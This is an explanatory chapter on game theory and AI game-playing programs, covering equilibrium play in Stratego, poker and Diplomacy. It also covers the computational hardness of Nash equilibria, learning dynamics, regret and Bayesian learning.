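
### Programs that aim for equilibrium

Poker players see only their own cards, so a good player has to bluff unpredictably. In 2017 the program Libratus outplayed champions at two-player poker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it made aggressive "overbets", very large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time. Winning a match like this doesn't show how close a program's strategy is to equilibrium.

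The most successful poker methods transform the game in a way that takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepNash, a Stratego program from the AI company DeepMind, played without any search during the game. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report that it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place. They aimed for equilibrium because it gives the best worst case, which they consider a good way to play against humans in zero-sum games.

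In its exact form, DeepNash's learning rule provably converges to an equilibrium. The program used a neural network to approximate that rule, and Perolat and colleagues did not measure how close its play came to an equilibrium. That would have required finding a best response to DeepNash, which they call computationally intractable in Stratego. Their description of DeepNash as an approximate equilibrium player therefore rests on the theory and on the program's results against people and other programs.

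Those results now look less impressive. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most players had left Gravon by 2022 and that DeepNash's opponents there were far from the top level. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

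Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program, Ataraxos, and gave it a harder test. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran of the game calls the best player ever. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Zewe (2026) reported the study's publication in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

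Ataraxos picks a new starting arrangement at random for each game and also randomizes its moves. Players noticed that its pieces were hard to read, and that it used some bluffs sparingly but made others that people consider far too risky. Its search method shows why a best response can be a bad idea. Before each move, Ataraxos simulates how the game might continue if both sides play like its own network, and shifts probability towards the moves that do well, with a penalty for straying too far from what the network would have done. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the network's rating without search, because the program was then exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

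Sokota and colleagues support their claims about Ataraxos with match results rather than a measurement of exploitability. The matches still provide a little evidence about exploitability, because Niemeijer had time and money to look for a weakness in a fixed strategy. He played two 50-game matches of Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. He lost the first, against a version without search, by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. He lost the second, against the full program, by 31 wins to 14 with 5 draws. The full program used the same distribution of starting arrangements and a similar style. If there was a weakness that a person could find in 50 games, either he didn't find it or the search covered it up.

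*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents an agent trained with an even simpler method. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a map, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent learned by playing against its current self for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its two months on the public ladder. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

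Straka and colleagues show that their agent wins, but they did not test whether an opponent trained to exploit it could do so. Some indirect evidence suggests that methods like theirs come close to equilibrium. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a study that questioned the field's long-held assumption that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones at games with hidden information. As Straka and colleagues summarise it, the study measured exploitability on standard benchmark games, and a well-tuned general method did as well as the specialised ones or better. But researchers can measure exploitability in those games because they are small, and a method that works there may be easier to exploit in Stratego or Generals.io.

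Search methods have kept improving too. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for a form of chess in which players can't see the whole board. All these games have two players with opposed interests, so the minimax theorem applies to them.

### How the guarantee fails with three players

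Three players each pick 0 or 1. If all three match, nobody gains or loses anything. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 and the other two gain 1 each. The payoffs always add up to zero, as in the games above.

Everyone mixing evenly is an equilibrium. Suppose you pick 0 while the other two mix evenly. With probability 1/4 both of them pick 0 and you get 0. With probability 1/4 both pick 1 and you lose 2. With probability 1/2 they differ, so one of them is the odd one out and you gain 1. Your average payoff is 0, and by symmetry it is also 0 if you pick 1. So nobody can gain by changing strategy, and each player's expected payoff in the equilibrium is 0.

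Now suppose the other two always pick 0. If you still mix evenly, half the time you match them and get 0, and half the time you are the odd one out and lose 2. Your average payoff is −1, although you are playing your part of an equilibrium exactly. Each of the others averages 1/2.

The most any strategy can guarantee in this game is −1, even though the equilibrium in which all three players mix evenly is worth 0 to each. If you pick 0 with probability $p$, you get $-2(1-p)$ against two players who always pick 0 and $-2p$ against two who always pick 1. These payoffs add up to −2, so at least one of them is −1 or worse.

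The proof of the guarantee fails here because it assumes a single opponent whose gain is your loss. Nash's condition rules out profitable changes by one player at a time, but here two players have changed together. They can do this without conspiring against you, because everyone picking 0 is also an equilibrium (anyone who deviated alone would lose 2), and they may be used to playing it. Your strategy then belongs to a different equilibrium from theirs, and with three players equilibria are not interchangeable.

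The same problem can arise with only two players if the game is not zero-sum. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts the stag is playing its part of an equilibrium, but gets nothing if the other player hunts hares. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, because defecting is best whatever the other player does.

### An equilibrium player among strangers

This problem arises on a large scale in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player acting alone makes little progress, because an attack usually needs support from a neighbouring unit, which often belongs to another player. The supporting order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they can coordinate only through their moves.

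Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021) trained an agent called DORA to play this game without any human data. On each turn, one neural network proposes a list of plausible orders for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium over the listed orders, as if the game ended after that turn, and draws its own orders from that equilibrium. There are often more than 10²⁰ possible orders, so the list can miss good ones. DORA therefore also tries small changes to its most probable orders and adds those that do best against the other players' current strategies. Training adjusts both networks towards the results of these calculations.

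The researchers first tested DORA on a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. They invited top players from an online Diplomacy site and let them practise against DORA as often as they liked. Over 26 official games DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria. As France, which wins only about a third of games between equally strong agents, it scored 73% before the correction.

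DORA was nevertheless far from equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained new agents solely to beat it. The best won 90.5% of games against the basic version and 85.8% against a version that also looked for new orders during play. An equilibrium strategy that played both sides equally often would have held any opponent to 50%. The researchers don't find this surprising, because an exploiter doesn't have to balance the probabilities of its own actions, which makes exploiting a fixed agent much easier than training one that is hard to exploit. Top players lost to DORA even after practising freely against it, so the failure of people to find a weakness in Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent is only weak evidence that there is none.

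In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play against six copies of another. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on them. A fourth agent, which I will call the human-started agent, used DORA's basic learning method but began from networks trained on human games and kept proposing human-like orders during training. The table gives the single agent's average score, which would be 14.3% if all seven players were equally good.

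| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Each agent did well when the other players played the way its training had prepared it for. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, which on its own suggests that DORA is much stronger, but one DORA among six SearchBots scored only 11.0%, less than an equal share. Among six DipNets, the weakest agents in the table, DORA scored 22.8% and SearchBot 49.4%.

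Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had roughly reached an equilibrium, but one very different from the equilibrium people play. For instance, two choices of where to attack may be equally good as long as everyone makes the same one, so a player used to the other choice gives orders that match nobody's. The researchers also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When one copy from either run played with six copies from the other, it scored only 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run, so even the same method led to different ways of playing.

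The scores fit this explanation well, but they don't prove that DORA was at an equilibrium of the seven-player game. The method has no guarantee of finding one with more than two players, and the exploiter tests covered only the two-player version. The practical lesson holds either way, because an agent trained only with itself did poorly among strangers. Not every game with many players causes this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play was enough for superhuman six-player poker, where players have much less need to cooperate.

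### Staying close to how people play

A year later, many of the same researchers changed the method so that the agent would learn an equilibrium compatible with human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, started from a policy τ that imitates people and gave each player a penalty for departing from it:

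$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s policy and $u_i$ is its ordinary payoff. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the human ones and is zero when they are the same. A larger λ makes the player imitate people more closely and give less weight to its own payoff.

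When the new agent, Diplodocus, predicts what the players will do, it draws a separate λ for each of them from a range. The range represents a population in which some people follow habit and others calculate more. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with a very small λ, so it plays close to a best response to a population of fairly sensible humans, instead of playing its part of an equilibrium that the humans don't know.

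The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA, also in the tournament, scored 13% and came 32nd. Three expert players judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which, and all picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Each version's average score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

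The tournament also included an agent trained as an approximate best response to the imitation policy alone. It scored 23% and ranked sixth. In a separate test among other programs it scored 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people blunder less often than the imitation policy does, so an agent trained only to exploit that policy learns to rely on blunders that people seldom make. How well a best response performs depends on how accurately it models the opponent, as the search without a penalty in Ataraxos also showed.

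More recent work has applied equilibrium-style training to other games that need cooperation, but without pairing agents with unfamiliar partners. Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play as a team against a "landlord", and their program beat the best earlier ones. The same program played both peasants, so the partners had learned to play together. The researchers also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25, and 78% of its games were perfect. Again, every player was a copy of Ataraxos. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that earlier Hanabi agents trained by self-play did poorly with people, so a developer can't infer from a near-perfect score among copies how the agent would do with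 a human partner.

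## Do agents that learn by trial and error reach equilibrium?

Most of the game-playing programs in the previous section became very strong by playing against themselves, but agents that keep adjusting their strategies may not, in general, reach an equilibrium. Economists have long defended the concept of equilibrium by saying that "the players will eventually get there", as *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) recounts. A group of learning agents is also a kind of computer, so it helps to know first how hard equilibria are to compute.

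### How hard is an equilibrium to compute?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one can find an equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. In the minimax theorem example, one chooses the row player's probability of top, $p$, and the largest number $v$ such that the row player's expected payoff is at least $v$ against either column. This is fast even for large games, because the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

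In other games there is no single quantity to maximise. In a two-player game, once we know which actions each player uses, we can easily find the equilibrium probabilities by solving linear equations and checking the result. But a player with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of actions to use, so two such players have about 10³⁰ possible pairs of sets.

Every known method for finding a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially long in some games. Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into a certain kind of search. The search takes place in an enormous network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. You are given one point with an arrow out and none in, and you can quickly look up the neighbours of any point. The line that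 starts there can't run back into itself, because the starting point has no arrow in and every later point on the line already has its one. The network is finite, so the line must end somewhere. Your task is to find an end other than the one you started from. Following the arrows will lead you to one, but it could take longer than the age of the universe.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means it belongs to the class PPAD and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem in PPAD. No fast method exists unless P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP in November 2026, but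 the original question is still open.

Equilibria are harder to compute in games with more players. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) explains that with three players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities even if all the payoffs are fractions. In that case, a computer cannot write an exact equilibrium as a list of fractions. Zero-sum games can also lose their computational advantage when teams play them. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that when two players face two others, even finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

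Accepting a rougher approximation helps only to a degree. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any strategies form a 1-equilibrium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best fast methods guarantee an ε of about 0.31 with two players and 0.5 with three, and that this ε approaches 1 as the number of players grows. They prove that, if PPAD-ETH holds, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method finds an ε-equilibrium in every game. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that solving the end-of-the-line problem takes nearly exponential time.

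In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a better-known relative of PPAD-ETH, by finding faster algorithms for a standard logic problem. Deng and colleagues note that this does not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, whose definition already allows for speedups of that size. OpenAI also proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Together with earlier work, this proof implies that in some games with many players, it is PPAD-hard even to find strategies at which all but a small share of the players are close to a best response. On balance, the year's results have strengthened the case that equilibria are hard to compute.

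These results concern the worst case, and many games are easy to solve. If P ≠ PPAD, however, no efficient learning rule can reach equilibrium quickly in every game, though one might still get there slowly.

### Why learners can circle an equilibrium

Learners can miss an equilibrium even when it is easy to compute. Many AI systems learn by gradient ascent, which means that at each step they shift their strategy a little in the direction that would raise their payoff fastest, given what the others are doing now. Suppose two such learners play matching pennies. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, shows heads with probability $1/2 + a$, and player 2 shows heads with probability $1/2 + b$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $4ab$ and player 2's is $-4ab$. A small increase in $a$ raises player 1's payoff by $4b$ times that increase, and a small increase in $b$ lowers player 2's by $4a$ times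 that increase. If both adjust at once with step size η, their new distances from 1/2 are

$$a' = a + 4\eta b, \qquad b' = b - 4\eta a .$$

When we square these and add them, the terms that contain $ab$ cancel:

$$a'^2 + b'^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(a^2 + b^2).$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium, unless they started exactly on it. With η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per step. If player 1 starts at 60% heads and player 2 at 50%, the distance starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.5 after about 82 steps, when the players have circled the equilibrium about two and a half times. From then on, the limits of 0 and 1 can stop a probability from moving further, but the distance never falls below 0.5.

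The players go round because each keeps adjusting to the other's changing strategy. When player 2 leans towards heads, player 1 shifts towards heads to match it, which makes player 2 shift towards tails, and so on. Smaller steps only slow the drift. With η = 0.005, the same drift takes about 8,000 steps. Exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to a best response, is $2(|a| + |b|)$. It rises from 0.2 at the start to at least 1 once the distance is 0.5.

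*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) shows that in other games besides matching pennies, plain gradient learning is always unstable at an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability. The replicator dynamic, the most widely used model of evolution in games, has the same problem. It increases an action's share of the population when that action does better than average. In two-player zero-sum games, it either orbits such an equilibrium at a constant distance or, in discrete steps, drifts away from it, according to *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025).

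Some learning methods can't represent an equilibrium that requires choosing between actions at random. For example, a program that estimates the value of each action and always takes the one with the highest estimate can't randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows which action it will take wins every round.

### What low regret guarantees

The circling learners may still be doing something right on average. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in hindsight from its best single fixed action. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two players' strategies in round $t$ and $u$ is player 1's expected payoff, player 1's regret after $T$ rounds is

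$$R_1 = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x, y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

A learning rule is called "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. Several simple rules achieve this, and their total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Gradient ascent is one of them if its steps are small enough for the number of rounds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, no-regret learning brings the players' average strategies to an equilibrium. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be those averages. Player 1's best fixed action would have earned $\max_x u(x, \bar{y})$ per round, and player 2's would have held player 1 to $\min_y u(\bar{x}, y)$. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel, because one player's gain was the other's loss:

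$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y).$$

The right side is the duality gap of the average strategies, so when both regrets per round approach zero, the gap does too. But the average strategies are not the ones the agents are using in any given round. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, point out that such guarantees can hold while the actual strategies diverge, cycle or behave chaotically. An opponent faces the agent's current strategy, which may be easy to exploit.

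Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that the joint pattern of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are easiest to understand by starting with correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that every player knows, then privately tells each player which action to take. No player can gain by ignoring this instruction if the others follow theirs.

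In the different-server game, the mediator could toss a coin. On heads it sends the first agent to server 1 and the second to server 2, and on tails it does the reverse. An agent that hears "server 1" knows that the other has heard "server 2", so obeying is its best choice. Neither agent is favoured, and both always meet the deadline and get 1, which is twice what they got in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

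Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, which requires only that no agent can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommendation. Suppose each agent can also tick a box that earns it an extra 0.1 whatever the others do, so that leaving the box empty is strictly dominated. The mediator tosses its coin as before but always recommends an empty box, and each agent gets 1 by following the recommendation. An agent that committed in advance to server 1 with the box ticked would avoid the other agent only half the time and average 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it does better by following the mediator. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though every action in it is strictly dominated. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told "server 1, empty box" would gain 0.1 by going to server 1 and ticking the box.

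Two learners that alternated between these combinations forever would have no regret in the sense defined above. Most practical learning rules would discover the box, but low regret alone does not guarantee that they will. A stricter measure, swap regret, compares what a player earned with what it would have earned if it had replaced one action with another every time it played the first. The two alternating learners would have a swap regret of 0.1 per round. If every player's swap regret per round approaches zero, joint play approaches the correlated equilibria, which exclude dominated actions.

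Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. When the payoffs are listed in a table, linear programming can find one, because the conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint outcomes. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently, and that condition is not linear. The advantage shrinks in games with many moves, where the table can be exponentially larger than the description of the game. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a correlated equilibrium in those games is no harder than the problems in PPAD when a mediator recommends a complete strategy to each player before play begins. The problem becomes PPAD-complete, even with two players, if the mediator may use only a limited number of combinations of strategies.

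### Is there a rule that works in every game?

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that a large family of learning rules cannot always avoid the circling. In these rules, called uncoupled, a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. This is a natural restriction for AI agents whose companies hide their goals from each other. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and no uncoupled rule can converge to it.

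Their proof is limited to rules that track only the player's current strategy. Toonsi and Shamma study rules that also have some memory, such as a running estimate of where payoffs are heading. For any game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, they find uncoupled rules of this kind that converge to it from nearby starting points. The rules still work if the payoffs change slightly. But for each such rule, there is another game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium that the rule does not reach.

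Their results also suggest that some equilibria are not worth reaching. Only learning rules whose own memory is unstable converge to the mixed equilibrium of a two-action coordination game, such as the stag hunt. Toonsi and Shamma consider such rules unsuitable as a model of learning.

Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They allowed any rule that moves the players continuously from their current strategies, even one that uses everyone's payoffs, as long as it involves no randomness or memory. They still found a game in which every such rule fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points. Each player has three actions, and ties between payoffs link the equilibria into a closed six-sided loop. The set of all strategy combinations is a solid shape with no holes. Roughly speaking, a rule that drew every starting point to the loop would have to shrink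 the solid shape onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible.

How much this matters depends on two assumptions. The first is that the game is degenerate, meaning here that its equilibria depend on exact ties, so almost any small change to the payoffs would break the loop into separate points. The second is a strict definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues call a combination of strategies chain recurrent if players following the rule could return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. They require the chain-recurrent combinations to be exactly the Nash equilibria, so a rule fails if it lets players linger or cycle anywhere else.

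They also proved a version for approximate equilibria that does not need exact ties. It covers a range of games around the original one, and their calculations suggest that it holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But the strict definition now requires every ε-equilibrium, and nothing else, to be chain recurrent. A developer who wanted an approximate equilibrium would be satisfied with a rule that reached any one of them.

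Biggar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier theorem, show that both assumptions are necessary for the original proof. If a game is not degenerate, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges from every starting point. They also construct more elaborate convergent rules that divide the strategy space into regions and move towards a different equilibrium in each.

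But to follow these rules, the players would have to know the equilibria already. Suppose someone could quickly compute a single step of the straight-line rule. The direction of that step defines a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that one can find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. Together, the two calculations would quickly find an equilibrium of any game, so P would equal PPAD. If someone could quickly compute steps of the more elaborate rules, randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, which is similarly unlikely.

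Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general, so that if players could efficiently compute each step of some convergent rule, P would equal PPAD. They prove a weaker statement about rules that come with an efficiently computable measure of progress, a number that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium. Such a rule would make PPAD equal to CLS, a class most researchers believe is smaller. The general conjecture is still open. It is hard to prove because a rule whose steps are easy to compute could still take exponentially many steps to reach equilibrium, which would not contradict the hardness of computing equilibria. They also show that one natural style of proof, which works out an equilibrium by querying the rule at various points, cannot succeed unless P = PPAD.

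The obstacle to a universal rule is therefore probably computational. Most AI training also falls outside the theorem of Milionis and colleagues, because it uses random samples and often keeps some memory of earlier steps. They acknowledge that randomness matters, since Hart and Mas-Colell later found a random, uncoupled rule that almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria. The hardness results suggest that any such rule would be very slow in some games. All these rules react to payoffs without forming beliefs about how opponents learn, unlike the Bayesian learners in the next section.

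### Where learning does reach equilibrium

If no practical rule works everywhere, any prediction of equilibrium has to depend on the particular game. Potential games are a favourable case. In these games, when one player alone changes its action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. When players take turns improving their own payoffs, each improvement therefore raises the potential. With finitely many actions, this cannot go on forever, so the players eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing alone.

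The different-server game is a potential game, with a potential of 1 if the agents use different servers and 0 otherwise. If both start on server 1 and only one reconsiders, it moves to server 2 and they reach an equilibrium. But if both always reconsider at the same moment, they both move to server 2, then both move back, and so on forever. So even in a potential game, reaching equilibrium can depend on when the agents update their choices. The equilibrium they reach is also not always the best one. The stag hunt is a potential game too, and two players who start by hunting hares will keep hunting hares.

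The other main case is two-player zero-sum games, where researchers have found several ways to stop the circling. The oldest is to use the average strategy instead of the latest one. In fictitious play, a method from around 1950, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of its opponent's past play, and the averages converge to an equilibrium. This is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the numbers inside two networks does not average their behaviour. One can instead keep all the old networks and pick one at random at the start of each game. Each round of fictitious play also requires a new best response, which in a large game is a whole training problem.

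Another remedy, called optimism, has each learner assume that the latest change in its payoffs will continue, so it responds to where its opponent seems to be heading. In matching pennies, player 1 replaces $b$ in its update with $2b - b_{\text{previous}}$, and player 2 does the same with $a$. With η = 0.05 and the same start as before, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% per step in the long run. After 82 steps it is about 0.018 instead of 0.5.

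Regularisation gets a similar result by pulling each player towards a reference strategy. Suppose that, besides its gradient step, each player in matching pennies moves 5% of the way back towards a reference of 50% heads. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then multiplied by 0.95² + 0.04 = 0.9425 at each step, so the players spiral inwards. They reach the equilibrium because the reference is already there. A fixed reference elsewhere would also stop the circling, but the players would settle slightly away from the equilibrium. If the reference were 60% heads for both players, they would settle at about 53% and 48% heads.

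Moving the reference can remove this error. If the players take 53% and 48% as their new reference and start again, they settle closer to the equilibrium, and each reset cuts the remaining distance to about a quarter of what it was. R-NaD, the learning rule behind the Stratego program DeepNash, moves its reference in this way. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) contrasts it with magnetic mirror descent, a related method that keeps its reference fixed and is guaranteed only to reach a point near the equilibrium, where play remains somewhat exploitable.

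Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, found that training could collapse into an easily exploited strategy when the reference lagged too far behind the current strategy. Savcı compared a reference that is reset at intervals, as in R-NaD, with a running average of past strategies. At conventional settings with the same average lag, 10 of 40 training runs collapsed with resets and none did with the running average. Over the full range of settings, there was no clear difference. These were small experiments by one independent researcher, so they are better evidence of a risk in tuning such methods than of which method to use.

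All these techniques once seemed to need their own proofs that the latest strategy converges. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a general way to get this from the older results about averages. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background but plays the running average of the strategies that the algorithm has produced so far. The difficulty is that the algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's latest background strategy $y_t$, while the player only faces the average $\bar{y}_t$. If payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover the missing information by subtraction:

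$$u(\cdot, y_t) = t\, u(\cdot, \bar{y}_t) - (t-1)\, u(\cdot, \bar{y}_{t-1}).$$

The background algorithms then behave exactly as if they were playing each other, and the players actually play the average, which was previously only calculated. The conversion works in every two-player game with a finite number of actions, and in games with more players if payoffs are sums of two-player interactions. It leads to Nash equilibrium only where the averages already did, as in zero-sum games.

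How quickly players approach equilibrium depends on what they can see. If each player learns what payoff every one of its actions would have earned, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. If each sees only the payoff of the action it took, as real agents usually do, the distance shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/5}$. Halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with about 256 times as many under the best earlier guarantee of the same kind. Both guarantees assume that every player uses the method.

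### Which training methods come closest?

These theorems describe players who update exact probabilities, while large AI systems use neural networks that only approximate them. The most direct evidence about such systems comes from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of general-purpose and specialised algorithms mentioned in connection with Generals.io. The team first needed a better way to measure performance, because researchers usually measured exploitability in tiny games or had programs play each other in large ones. Results between programs can mislead, because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A.

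Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five larger zero-sum games. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player in these games can face between 6 million and 27 million situations, yet the calculation takes less than two minutes on an ordinary computer.

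They then compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each from new random starts. Four algorithms came from research on games: one based on fictitious play, one that repeatedly adds best responses to a pool of strategies, one based on minimising regret, and R-NaD. The other three were general policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to increase its payoff. They included PPO, a standard method for training single agents, and magnetic mirror descent.

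None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the general ones. R-NaD and the method based on fictitious play matched or approached them in some cases but usually did worse, and the other two were mostly far behind. Results were similar when the trained programs played each other directly.

This is consistent with the matching-pennies calculation, in which following the gradient led away from equilibrium, because the general methods do more than follow the gradient. They reward a policy for staying random, which pulls it towards an even mix, and they limit how far it can change in one update. Rudolph and colleagues used a stronger reward for randomness than is common in single-agent training. They suggest that earlier studies may have found PPO weak partly because nobody had tuned it properly for these games.

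They avoid claiming that general methods are always better. Four of their five games are much alike, and they tested only one version of each older approach, although dozens exist. They also stopped every run after 10 million steps, even though preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. The comparison supports simple, well-regularised self-play as a way to train an agent for a two-player zero-sum game, but provides no such support for pricing algorithms that learn in a shared market, where the firms' interests partly coincide and each firm chooses its own learning rule.

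## Can agents that model each other learn their way to equilibrium?

Most learners in the previous section reacted to their payoffs. An agent can instead form beliefs about how its opponent plays. It assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays a best response to them. Game theorists call this Bayesian or rational learning.

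An opponent that is also learning follows a single policy from the first round if it has a fixed starting belief and a fixed way of updating and responding, however much its actions change. The agent modelling it therefore has a fixed policy to learn.

### What a grain of truth achieves

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian learners who repeat the same game forever approach equilibrium play if each player's prior (its initial beliefs) doesn't rule out anything that can actually happen. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player to give its opponents' true strategies a positive probability, however small, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. The players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs, share a common prior or believe that the others are rational.

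Suppose player 1 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks player 2 is using one of three strategies. Player 1 assigns probability 0.5 to "always defect", 0.3 to a "coin-tosser", who cooperates at random half the time, and 0.2 to "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Player 1 therefore expects cooperation in the first round with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35.

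Player 2 then cooperates. Grim trigger made this certain, the coin-tosser would have done it half the time, and "always defect" never would. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{grim} \mid \text{cooperation}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0} \approx 0.57 .$$

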